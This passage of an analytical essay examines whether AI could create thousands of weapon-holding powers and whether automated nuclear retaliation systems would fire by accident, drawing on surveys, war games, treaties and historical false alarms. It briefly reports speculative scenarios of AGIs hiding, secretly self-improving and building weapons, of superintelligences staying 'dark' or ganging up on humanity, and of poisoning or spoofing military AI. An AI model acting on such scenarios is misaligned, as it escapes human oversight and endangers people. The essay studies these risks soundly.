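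That makes 11 possible newcomers. If all of them built a bomb, there would be 20 nuclear states, about as many as Kennedy feared for the 1970s. Even if every state had one, there would be fewer than 200. Thousands of nuclear-style powers would have to include companies, armed movements or individuals, and few of these could obtain fissile material. Writers who worry about such large numbers are therefore thinking of other weapons.

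### How AI could create more owners

Advanced AI might make other weapons of mass destruction available to people without rare skills. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an AI system could guide a small group through designing a deadly pathogen, obtaining materials and spreading it. It also reports that by 2025 some advanced systems without biological safeguards outperformed experts on many virology tests. Answering test questions is easier than making a working pathogen, so these results are better evidence of what the systems know than of whether they could help someone make a weapon.

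Their historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They believe a similar group with AI assistance could do far more damage. But the attack also shows that a group can have such a weapon and still kill far fewer people than a nuclear arsenal could. AI could create thousands of nuclear-style powers only if it enabled ordinary groups to kill on that scale.

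Cyberattack is another possibility. At present, only states or highly skilled specialists can carry out the most sophisticated attacks on power grids or water systems. AI could search for software flaws continuously and attack many targets at once. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the attacker has the advantage in both biology and infrastructure. Cures take longer to develop than pathogens take to spread, and operators may leave infrastructure software unpatched for years because the systems have to keep running.

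The most speculative possibility is a factory that can build copies of itself. Seth Herd discusses this in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He assumes that researchers succeed in making AGIs obey their owners. In his scenario, if the first owners don't stop others from building their own, obedient AGIs spread. Sooner or later, an owner tells one to hide, set up self-replicating factories, use them to make itself more intelligent, and develop weapons until one will work.

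### Whether these weapons could be used for a second strike

A group that can kill millions may not have a second-strike capability. Its weapon must survive an attack and reach the enemy, and the group must be able to tell who attacked. Potential attackers must also know about the weapon, and a machine must be able to trigger it. Submarine-launched missiles meet these conditions fairly well, partly because radar and satellites can usually trace an attack to its source.

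An engineered pathogen would probably survive an attack. Because it multiplies after release, a small stock could be enough, and the owner could hide more than one. A machine could in principle release it. It would be hard to aim, because a contagious disease would spread to neutral countries and probably back to the owner's people, so it would resemble Kahn's Doomsday Machine more than a missile. A vaccine would protect the owner only if there was time to give it to everyone.

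Identifying an enemy would be difficult too. If the first attack was also biological, sensors for flashes and tremors would not detect it. Doctors might need weeks to establish that it was an attack, and investigators might need longer to find out who was responsible.

Software is easier to trigger automatically, and copies of it can survive almost anywhere. But it makes a poor threat, because the enemy may not believe the threat unless the owner reveals which flaw the weapon exploits, and the enemy could then fix that flaw. A routine update could also disable the weapon without the owner knowing, although this is less likely where operators are slow to patch. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, so an automatic system might retaliate against the wrong country. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack could kill as many people as a nuclear arsenal.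 Hendrycks and colleagues think that even an AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a state's critical infrastructure would leave that state's nuclear deterrent intact.

Self-replicating factories do not exist, so any estimate of their usefulness for retaliation is a guess. Herd imagines them underground or far from Earth, where they might survive an attack, and the AI running them could order a counterattack without human involvement. But they would need time to grow, and he expects their owners to keep them secret. A secret factory, like a secret doomsday machine, deters nobody and is better suited to a surprise attack.

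An owner might still automate a weapon that makes a poor deterrent. A frightened company or militia, for example, could overestimate what the weapon can do. A system that is bad at identifying enemies can still fire by accident, and may even be more likely to do so. But most owners would have less reason to build an automatic system around a weapon that they cannot aim or use as a credible threat.

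### Whether many AI powers could coexist

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep the number of AI powers small. They think states can deter one another, and expect a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under it, any state that races to dominate the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking or, in the worst case, by bombing its data centres. In their view, terrorists and other rogue actors are too unpredictable for threats to restrain them reliably, so states must deny them the means.

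The means are mainly the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI, which few companies can make. Under the proposal, governments would treat these chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check that chips were still in the declared data centre, and a chip that crossed a forbidden border could switch itself off. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and stop the models from helping users with weapons.

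One weakness of the comparison with uranium is that a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. If someone steals or publishes the weights of a dangerous model, inspectors cannot recover every copy, and chip controls then help only as long as the model needs hardware that rogue groups cannot get. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible if dangerous models can run on common computers. The paper's plan assumes that computing power will remain a bottleneck.

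Herd also thinks that AGI will spread unless someone stops it, but he doubts that many owners could coexist for long. He compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. They would all be better off if nobody attacked, but each has reason to fear that another will attack first, and the first to attack probably wins. He thinks a handful of powerful AIs controlled by a few governments could coexist for a while, though not indefinitely, and points out that the nuclear standoff has had only nine participants. After discussing the essay with readers, he concluded that the first owners would probably try to stop AGI from spreading further, and he hopes they will do it through a global moratorium.

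The investor Albert Wenger draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), on his site Continuations. He was answering Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for a Manhattan Project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Wenger argues that nuclear war became suicidal only because spies leaked the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, which created a second nuclear power. Many ASIs might restrain one another in the same way. An ASI that tried to dominate would expect the others to destroy it, so it might stay "dark" by not gathering enough resources to attract attention. Wenger accepts that the ASIs might also gang up on humanity.

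Wenger and Herd both expect powerful AIs to hide, but Wenger expects a hidden AI to stay small because growth would reveal it, while Herd expects it to grow in secret until it can win. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on whether rivals can detect growth in time. Wenger's historical example has only two powers, so it is thin evidence for a world of thousands.

Another reason some philosophers prefer many AI powers to one is that at least some of the many are likely to be friendly. Suppose one superintelligent AI in ten shares human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, the winner has a one in ten chance of being friendly. If many survive, about a tenth of them should be friendly, and people could form alliances with them, as small states do with large ones. These philosophers concede that constant war among the AIs could kill human bystanders.

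In the basic model, the leading AI eliminates the second if it can prepare an attack before the second has caught up and prepared a defence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. If the second AI is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 35 and it loses. If it is only 5 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and both survive. Easy copying shortens the delay, which makes a world of many powers more likely, but it can't save the second AI if a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack.

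Automatic retaliation would have little use whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If the first attacker usually wins, the number of owners soon falls to one. If defence usually works, many owners survive but have less need to threaten retaliation. Thousands of owners would have reason to keep retaliatory weapons only if the weapons were easy to copy and hard to defend against, and no attacker could find and destroy them all first. Hidden stocks of a pathogen come closest to meeting these conditions, but their owners would struggle to aim them at a specific target.

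## Whether powers would hand retaliation to machines

An owner of a nuclear-style weapon does not have to automate retaliation. As far as outsiders know, people still decide whether to retaliate in all nine nuclear states, and the only disputed exception is Russia's Perimeter system. Premise 2 of the argument is that many future owners will automate the decision. They might do this because an attack could kill their leaders, because warning could come too late for anyone to decide, or because enemies might doubt that a person would give the order.

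### Small powers and the loss of the capital

A large nuclear power can spread the authority to retaliate over many people and places, including submarines, aircraft and buried command posts. An attacker would have to disable all of them at almost the same time. A small power may have one capital, one command post and a few dozen weapons. A single missile could kill everyone authorized to order retaliation and leave the weapons intact but useless. A small power therefore has more reason than a large one to want a system that can retaliate without its leaders.

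Instead of automating retaliation, a power could authorize officers in advance to launch, as American presidents did. But a ruler who fears a coup may not trust any officers with the weapons. Because a machine cannot join a coup, automation may appeal more to an insecure dictator or the head of a militia than it did to the superpowers.

North Korea comes closest to automatic retaliation. Its September 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether officers or a machine would launch the strike, so it may describe delegation to people.

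A machine that sends the launch order is no help if the attack has also destroyed the weapons. A power with a few missiles at known sites may want to launch them before the enemy's arrive, which would require a machine that fires on warning. Such a machine would be riskier than Perimeter, because it would act on radar or satellite signals without waiting for an explosion.

### Shorter warning times

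Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe the worry that a victim would have less time to respond to an attack with new systems such as hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones. If a leader did not have time to wake up, listen to a briefing and decide, only a machine could launch before the attack landed.

Short warning requires a fast launch only if a state would lose its ability to retaliate by waiting. A state with submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days later. A government can also automate the warning and leave the launch decision to people. AI might sort through radar and satellite data faster than people can, which would give leaders more time to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this would help less against an enemy with a small arsenal, because there would be less data to sort.

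### Threats that nobody can withdraw

The American strategist Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automatic launch system could likewise force an opponent to back down by leaving a government unable to do so. The system would launch however ruinous the result, unless someone had programmed it to take that into account.

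A power that hands retaliation to a machine is like a driver who throws out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. If both drivers do this, they crash. Automatic retaliation is therefore most useful to the first power that adopts it, and becomes more dangerous as others copy it.

An automatic retaliation system deters an enemy only if the enemy believes that it exists and is switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that an owner could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or send private messages about it. They add that the owner might prefer to stay vague, since even some chance that the system is on could make a threat more believable. By the same reasoning, a government that falsely claimed to have automated its weapons might gain some of the deterrence without any risk of an accidental firing. In a world of many powers, some of the automatic systems that governments claim to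 have might therefore not exist.

### Whether Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient

In interviews with Thompson, Yarynich argued that Perimeter made the world safer. He reasoned that leaders who are sure their country will retaliate even after their deaths can wait out a doubtful warning. If radar shows missiles that may not exist, they can switch the system on and wait to see whether any explosions follow.

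Perimeter addressed only one of a leader's two fears about waiting. It protected the order to retaliate but not the missiles that would carry it out, so a Soviet leader who waited might still have lost much of the land-based force. Russia apparently kept Perimeter and still prepares to launch on warning, which suggests that this second fear survived. If the system had made waiting safe, Russia would have had less need for that policy.

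The best-known Soviet false alarm happened in 1983, when Petrov disregarded a satellite report of an attack. Perimeter entered service two years later, so the incident cannot show whether the system made leaders more willing to wait during an alarm. To confirm that it did, historians would need a later alarm in which a leader chose to wait because Perimeter was available.

Even if an automatic system makes leaders more patient, it could itself fire by accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that one serious false alarm occurs every ten years and that leaders would launch in response to one in 100. The chance of a mistaken launch is then one in 1,000 per year. If an automatic system makes leaders ten times less likely to launch, that chance falls to one in 10,000. The system makes its owner safer overall only if its own chance of firing by accident is below nine in 10,000 per year. Nobody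 has good figures for how much such a system reduces mistaken launches by leaders or how often it would fire by accident, so the claim about Perimeter remains plausible but unproven.

The argument also applies only to a machine that launches after detecting explosions. A machine that launches on warning gives its owner no reason to be patient, since it may fire while the leaders are still wondering whether the warning is real.

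### How people react to an automated threat

In *Out of the Loop*, the longer preprint of their study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report three survey experiments in Britain on whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. Respondents read about a crisis set in 2030, in which the war in Ukraine has ended, Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend. Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft.

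In the first version of the crisis, Putin gives a vague warning and adds only that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack. The respondents then read a second version, in which Russia explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Half of the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that Russian AI systems would launch automatically, that a computer would have the final say, and that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on.

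Schwartz and Horowitz gave this test to 800 members of the public in September 2023. Respondents who read about the automated threat thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry it out than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also less willing to defy it, with 20 per cent strongly opposing the use of missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. They also thought Russia was over 13 points more likely to use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO did nothing to trigger the threat.

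Making the threat explicit also had a large effect, whether people or machines controlled the launch. After the vague warning, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

The second experiment, in February 2024, tested milder wording on about 1,060 members of the public. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who or what would have the final say, because a real system might include an override. The third, in October 2024, tested the same wording on 117 members of parliament, who each read both explicit threats in random order.

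The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the threat that Putin controlled.

| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia carries out the threat | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
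| Expected chance of mistaken nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because the technology was new and no one could reason with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine.

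These experiments measured how the targets of a threat respond, not whether a leader would build the machine. Respondents were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which removed the owner's hardest problem of convincing an adversary of that. The machine in the scenario responds to conventional aircraft and missiles, so it is more like Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine than a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack.

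The results still support premise 2 to some extent, because they show that an owner could gain something from automation. The gain looks modest among MPs, who would matter most in a crisis, and Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from the MPs' answers on credibility that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited. The public's greater fear of a mistake might push an opponent to give in, or it might put the owner off building the system. That fear is not evidence of how often a real system would fail.

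### War games in which players automated launch

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues studied the decision from the owner's side in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). They ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In the second, which was more violent, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

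The researchers varied the teams' ability to hack and their vulnerability to hacking. Some teams learned that the enemy could probably break into their nuclear command system and stop them from launching for an unknown length of time. Some learned that they could do this to the enemy. Others had both the vulnerability and the ability, or neither.

Many teams with the weakness tried to compensate for it by giving lower commanders advance authority to launch or by automating the launch. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another wanted to disconnect its command system and bring it to "an autonomous level". A third authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate against a nuclear attack or a successful hack, and planned to tell the enemy so. Several teams hoped such measures would also make the enemy less confident in its hacking.

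The "many teams" that Schneider and colleagues say responded in this way include those that chose delegation as well as those that chose automation. The third team, for example, still left the decision to people. The games therefore show that some educated adults will remove human control when they fear losing the ability to retaliate, but not how often a government would do so. Most players were American, only about one in six claimed nuclear expertise, and none had to live with the results of their decisions.

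The researchers deliberately made the hacking threat severe. They admit that a single hack is unlikely to disable a nuclear force unless its command system is highly centralized and has very few back-ups. That limits what we can predict from the games about the United States or Russia, but the description fits a small power with one capital.

The games give some indirect evidence against the claim that automation makes leaders patient. The claim is that leaders who fear losing the ability to retaliate will be tempted to strike early, and that automation removes this temptation. No team that had the weakness but could not hack the enemy used nuclear weapons in either scenario. Many of those players reported that the weakness had made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. The teams that did use nuclear weapons, in 9 per cent of the games in the second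 scenario, could all hack the enemy. Fear alone did not make players launch, so automation would have had no hasty launch to prevent. The evidence is indirect because no team had to judge whether a warning of incoming missiles was real.

In another exercise, a tabletop game for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), players discounted information from AI tools and trusted human advisers more. This looks like the opposite result, but a leader who distrusts a machine's advice during a crisis might still want a machine that would retaliate if the leader and advisers were all killed.

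### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States should consider its own version of Perimeter. They argued that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and give the order, and that an enemy who noticed this might think it could win by striking first. Their remedy was "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", which they admitted might seem unfathomable. They returned to the subject in a later article, and Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their aim as deterring a nuclear attack on Washington.

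Even some people who favour AI in nuclear forces oppose letting machines decide to retaliate. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, think AI could improve early warning and help to verify arms agreements. But they want a human in the loop for every decision to use a nuclear weapon, because accountable people should weigh such grave consequences. Other critics point to the speed of automatic systems. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, and although the market recovered, nobody could undo a nuclear strike.

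Another objection is that the United States already has other ways to survive decapitation: submarines, airborne command posts and a history of giving commanders advance authority. It could strengthen any of these without removing people from the decision. The speakers in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* also think the United States does not need an automated chain of command, although they believe Russia does. If the case for a dead hand depends on a lack of alternatives, it is weaker for the United States than for almost any other power.

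### Why an owner might refuse

The simplest reason to expect governments to keep the decision is that leaders dislike giving up power. An automatic system would take away the most important choice they could face. It would also stop them from negotiating, accepting a limited attack or surrendering to save the survivors. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that leaders may be reluctant to activate such a system for these reasons, and the officials Kahn briefed in the 1950s disliked his imaginary version. Nearly all the scholars who write about automation, including the optimists, see substantial risk in removing people from nuclear decisions.

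The short historical record also suggests that most powers would not hand retaliation to machines. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. Most of them have feared a surprise attack at some time, but only one is publicly known to have come close to automating its response. However, that state was a superpower with thousands of weapons, so smaller and more vulnerable powers may show less restraint.

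Premise 2 could be true even if most owners did not automate retaliation. To use invented figures, if 3,000 actors had nuclear-style weapons and only one in 30 automated them, there would be 100 automatic systems. Nine governments might all refuse to automate, but among thousands of owners, many of them companies or armed movements with no parliament, press or professional army to object, a few would probably do it.

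An owner could also give up control without deciding to. Suppose a warning system recommends retaliation and an officer has two minutes to approve it. If the system has been right in every drill, the officer may approve by habit. Psychologists call this tendency to trust a machine too readily automation bias. The system would still formally require human approval, but it might behave almost like an automatic one.

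### What governments have promised

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in 2022 in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The French and British wording commits them to "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision, so it covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the launch itself.

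On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that the United States and China would maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their affirmation was narrower because it did not mention the information behind the decision, but it included China. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, Trump had not rescinded the understanding, and that it did not fully answer the concern about AI.

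A year later, UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI will not on their own initiate a decision to use the weapons. It also put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

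The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear state voted in favour, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France, Britain and the United States had already promised human control, so these votes are not a simple rejection of it. The three objected that the text left out the benefits AI might bring to command systems. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and did not account for differences in how nuclear states run them. Still, the states the resolution was aimed at declined to support it, even though it is not legally binding.

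### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meetings in November 2026 produced two separate statements that are easy to confuse. The three-way declaration by China, Russia and the United States contains nothing about AI or human control of weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. Three of its four points deal with reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. In the fourth, the three countries renew the Reagan-Gorbachev pledge and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times.

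The other statement, from US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, concerns only Trump and Xi. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said the two agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

If Bessent described it accurately, this agreement is broader than the one Biden and Xi made, because it also covers conventional operations. He did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action. The agreement may also be weaker, because Biden and Xi promised human control, whereas Bessent spoke of a human "being involved". That wording would allow an officer to switch on a machine that later fires by itself.

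Russia, the one country known to have built something close to an automatic retaliation system, is not part of the agreement Bessent described. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control, but that Russia has not.

Promises about AI leave another gap, because automatic retaliation doesn't require AI. Perimeter needed only sensors, communication links and fixed rules. An owner could connect a seismometer to a launch circuit and still claim to have kept such a promise. The UN resolution's main demand covers all nuclear command systems, but its request for published policies applies only to those with AI, and Bessent's account is also about AI.

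### Whether anyone could check

Whether a launch needs human approval depends mostly on software, wiring and orders, which are harder to verify than silos that inspectors can count or bombers that satellites can photograph. Nuclear states hide the details of their command systems because an enemy who understood the systems could attack them. Mennesson and Harjani describe these systems as isolated and opaque by design, and note that governments have consistently been reluctant to disclose how they work. They add that diplomats still have to decide what counts as human control or oversight, which would have to happen before anyone could check for it.

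An inspection would also prove little about whether people would control later launches. A government could show inspectors a launch console with a crew and a button, then bypass it the next day. Inspecting a system like Perimeter would prove even less, because a message from the General Staff was reportedly enough to activate it in a crisis.

Some violations of a pledge not to automate retaliation might come to light anyway, because an owner who automated to frighten an enemy would want the enemy to know. The pledge would be much harder to enforce against an owner who automated only to be sure of revenge, since that owner could keep the machine secret, as the Soviet Union did.

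Governments could do more than repeat the principle. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn it into operational safeguards. For example, states might explain in general terms how many people must approve a launch, or tell each other about exercises that test their command systems. Such measures would make an automatic system harder to hide from the many officers and engineers needed to run it, some of whom might object or talk, as Yarynich eventually did. They would not prove that a state has no such system.

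### Whether the pledges would bind newcomers

Existing promises would do little to restrain new nuclear states. The 2022 and 2024 statements apply only to the governments that made them. A new nuclear state might have voted for the UN resolution before it had nuclear weapons, and going back on that vote could embarrass it. But almost any state that builds a bomb now will first have to leave or violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is legally binding. A government that has already accepted the consequences of doing that is unlikely to be deterred from ignoring a non-binding resolution.

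The established powers could make human control a condition of recognition, aid or protection for a new nuclear state. They would be more persuasive if they had accepted inspections of their own systems. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the limits on what the UN resolution can achieve. Each would also make such a bargain harder to reach.

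Companies and armed movements have no vote at the United Nations and no part in these agreements. A government could forbid automatic retaliation within its territory, but a group with a hidden pathogen would already be breaking the law by possessing it. Most of the thousands of owners in premise 1 would have to be companies or armed movements, so the promises made so far would cover few of them.

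## How automatic retaliation could fire without an attack

The argument's third premise is that each automatic retaliation system has a nonzero chance of firing by accident each year. Nobody has reported such a firing, but this is weak evidence of safety because the only known candidate is Perimeter, which the Soviet military planned to switch on only in a crisis. Early-warning systems provide better evidence because they use the same kinds of sensors, computers and cables that an automatic system would need. They have produced many false alarms, and each time people recognized the mistake before anyone launched a weapon.

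### Sensors that misread what they detect

In October 1960 an American radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the operators quickly understood that the report was false.

Later systems had similar trouble. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that American satellites looked for the heat of a burning rocket motor and compared it with that of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can give off a similar signal. Engineers could have made the satellites less sensitive, but the satellites might then have missed a real attack.

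Duty officers therefore often had to check doubtful signals. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, or almost two a week. In the same 18 months they called four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They never called a missile attack conference, the final stage, which includes the President.

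Two of the four serious alarms came from real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected part of an old rocket about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. The Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the warning system calculated an unusual set of possible targets for one of them.

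Sunlight on clouds caused the Soviet alarm that Petrov disregarded on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a tense period in which the United States was preparing to station new missiles in Europe. Petrov acted partly on an educated guess, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. His briefings had led him to expect a massive attack, but his monitors showed only five missiles, and ground radars showed none. Neither point was conclusive, because five missiles might have been the start of a larger attack and the radars could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon.

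In 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian rocket launched to study the northern lights. The National Security Archive notes that Russia went on high alert. The radar worked properly, but Russia misjudged what the rocket was for.

### Faults inside the warning network

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, reported a huge Soviet attack. Engineers had been testing the computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning displays. Ten fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft took off, though the President was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that version a distortion and reports that NORAD's commander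 later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, describes one of these alarms in his memoirs. Odom phoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this alarm to November 1979, and the arms-control specialist Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980.

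The June alarm came from a communications check. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that its lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. At about 2:26 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and bomber crews started their engines.

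Officers phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing and could not see what its own equipment was sending out. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the warning was false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. This set off a second false alarm, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

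An engineer could program a machine to make the same three checks, but someone would have to think of them in advance. Before June 1980, nobody had thought to let NORAD see its own outgoing messages.

### Stray explosions, silence and sabotage

A system like Perimeter ignores reports of missiles and waits for signs of a nuclear explosion. It can still detect an explosion that never happened, as with the earthquake and the severed cable. It can also detect a real explosion that wasn't an attack, such as the accidental detonation of one of the owner's own warheads. If terrorists set off a bomb and the system fires at an uninvolved foreign government, that is strictly speaking a misdirected retaliation rather than an accidental firing, but it would kill just as many innocent people.

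Such a system must also determine whether the leaders are dead, and its only evidence is that they have stopped answering. A power cut, a fire at a telephone exchange or a bad software update could produce the same silence. The American alarm of November 1961 began when Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and the early-warning radars. The cause was an overheated motor at one relay station in Colorado, although the *New York Times* reported that equipment at the air-defence headquarters was to blame.

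Someone might also trigger the system on purpose. The enemy it threatens has no reason to do this, but a third party might want the two to destroy each other. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes two ways to mislead an AI system. An attacker can feed it false data designed to make it confidently wrong, or tamper with its training data so that it learns the wrong lesson. A simple system with fixed rules has no training data to corrupt, but anyone who discovers the rules knows which signals to forge. With thousands of owners, there would be many more third parties, some of whom might gain from a war between others.

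### How two machines would have handled the alarms

Suppose engineers had connected the weapons to one of two machines. The first launches as soon as the warning network reports incoming missiles. The second works like a crewless version of Perimeter and fires only if leaders have switched it on, its sensors detect nuclear explosions, and it has lost contact with them. The table shows what each machine would probably have done, and whether an independent sensor of a different kind would have stopped the first from launching.

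| Alarm | Cause | Launches on warning | Would a second sensor have stopped it? | Needs all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | Launch | Warning satellites were not yet in service | No launch |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Falling rocket debris | Launch | Probably | No launch |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack on live displays | Launch | Yes | No launch |
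| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | Soviet training launch | Possible launch | Perhaps not, because the missiles were real | No launch |
| NORAD, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Launch both times | Yes | No launch |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Launch | Yes | No launch |
| Russia, January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | Probable launch | Perhaps not, because the rocket was real | No launch |

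The launch-on-warning machine would have started a nuclear war several times, partly because it is so crude. A sensible designer would have required confirmation from a second sensor, which would have prevented most of the launches. But a satellite and a radar might well both detect a real but harmless rocket, and the second sensor would then confirm a false alarm.

The other machine would not have fired in any of these incidents, because they were all false reports of missiles, which it ignores, and none involved an explosion. The table may therefore make it look safer than it is. A fair test would need a record of how often its sensors wrongly detect explosions and how often its links fail in a crisis. Russia has not published such a record for Perimeter.

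### Why most warnings would be false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system would produce mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a country suffers an attack once every 1,000 years on average. Its warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, but also produces one convincing false alarm every 100 years.

Over 100,000 years there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also produce 1,000 false indications, so only about 9 per cent of the 1,099 indications would be real. A machine that launched on every indication would fire by accident about ten times for each real attack it answered.

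Even if the system detected every attack, the share of its indications that were real would still be about 9 per cent. Reducing false indications to one every 10,000 years would raise that share to about 91 per cent.

The better an automatic retaliation system deters attacks, the less its owner should trust its alarms, because a larger share of them will be false. If deterrence reduces attacks to one in 10,000 years, and false alarms still come once in 100 years, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real.

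People can judge an alarm partly by how likely an attack was before it went off. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that tensions were fairly low in November 1979, so officers were sceptical from the start. A machine with a fixed threshold would treat an alarm the same way in a calm period as in a crisis. Designers could make it account for political tension, but it would then be most ready to fire in a crisis, when bombing and hacking are most likely to produce false signals.

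### When separate conditions fail together

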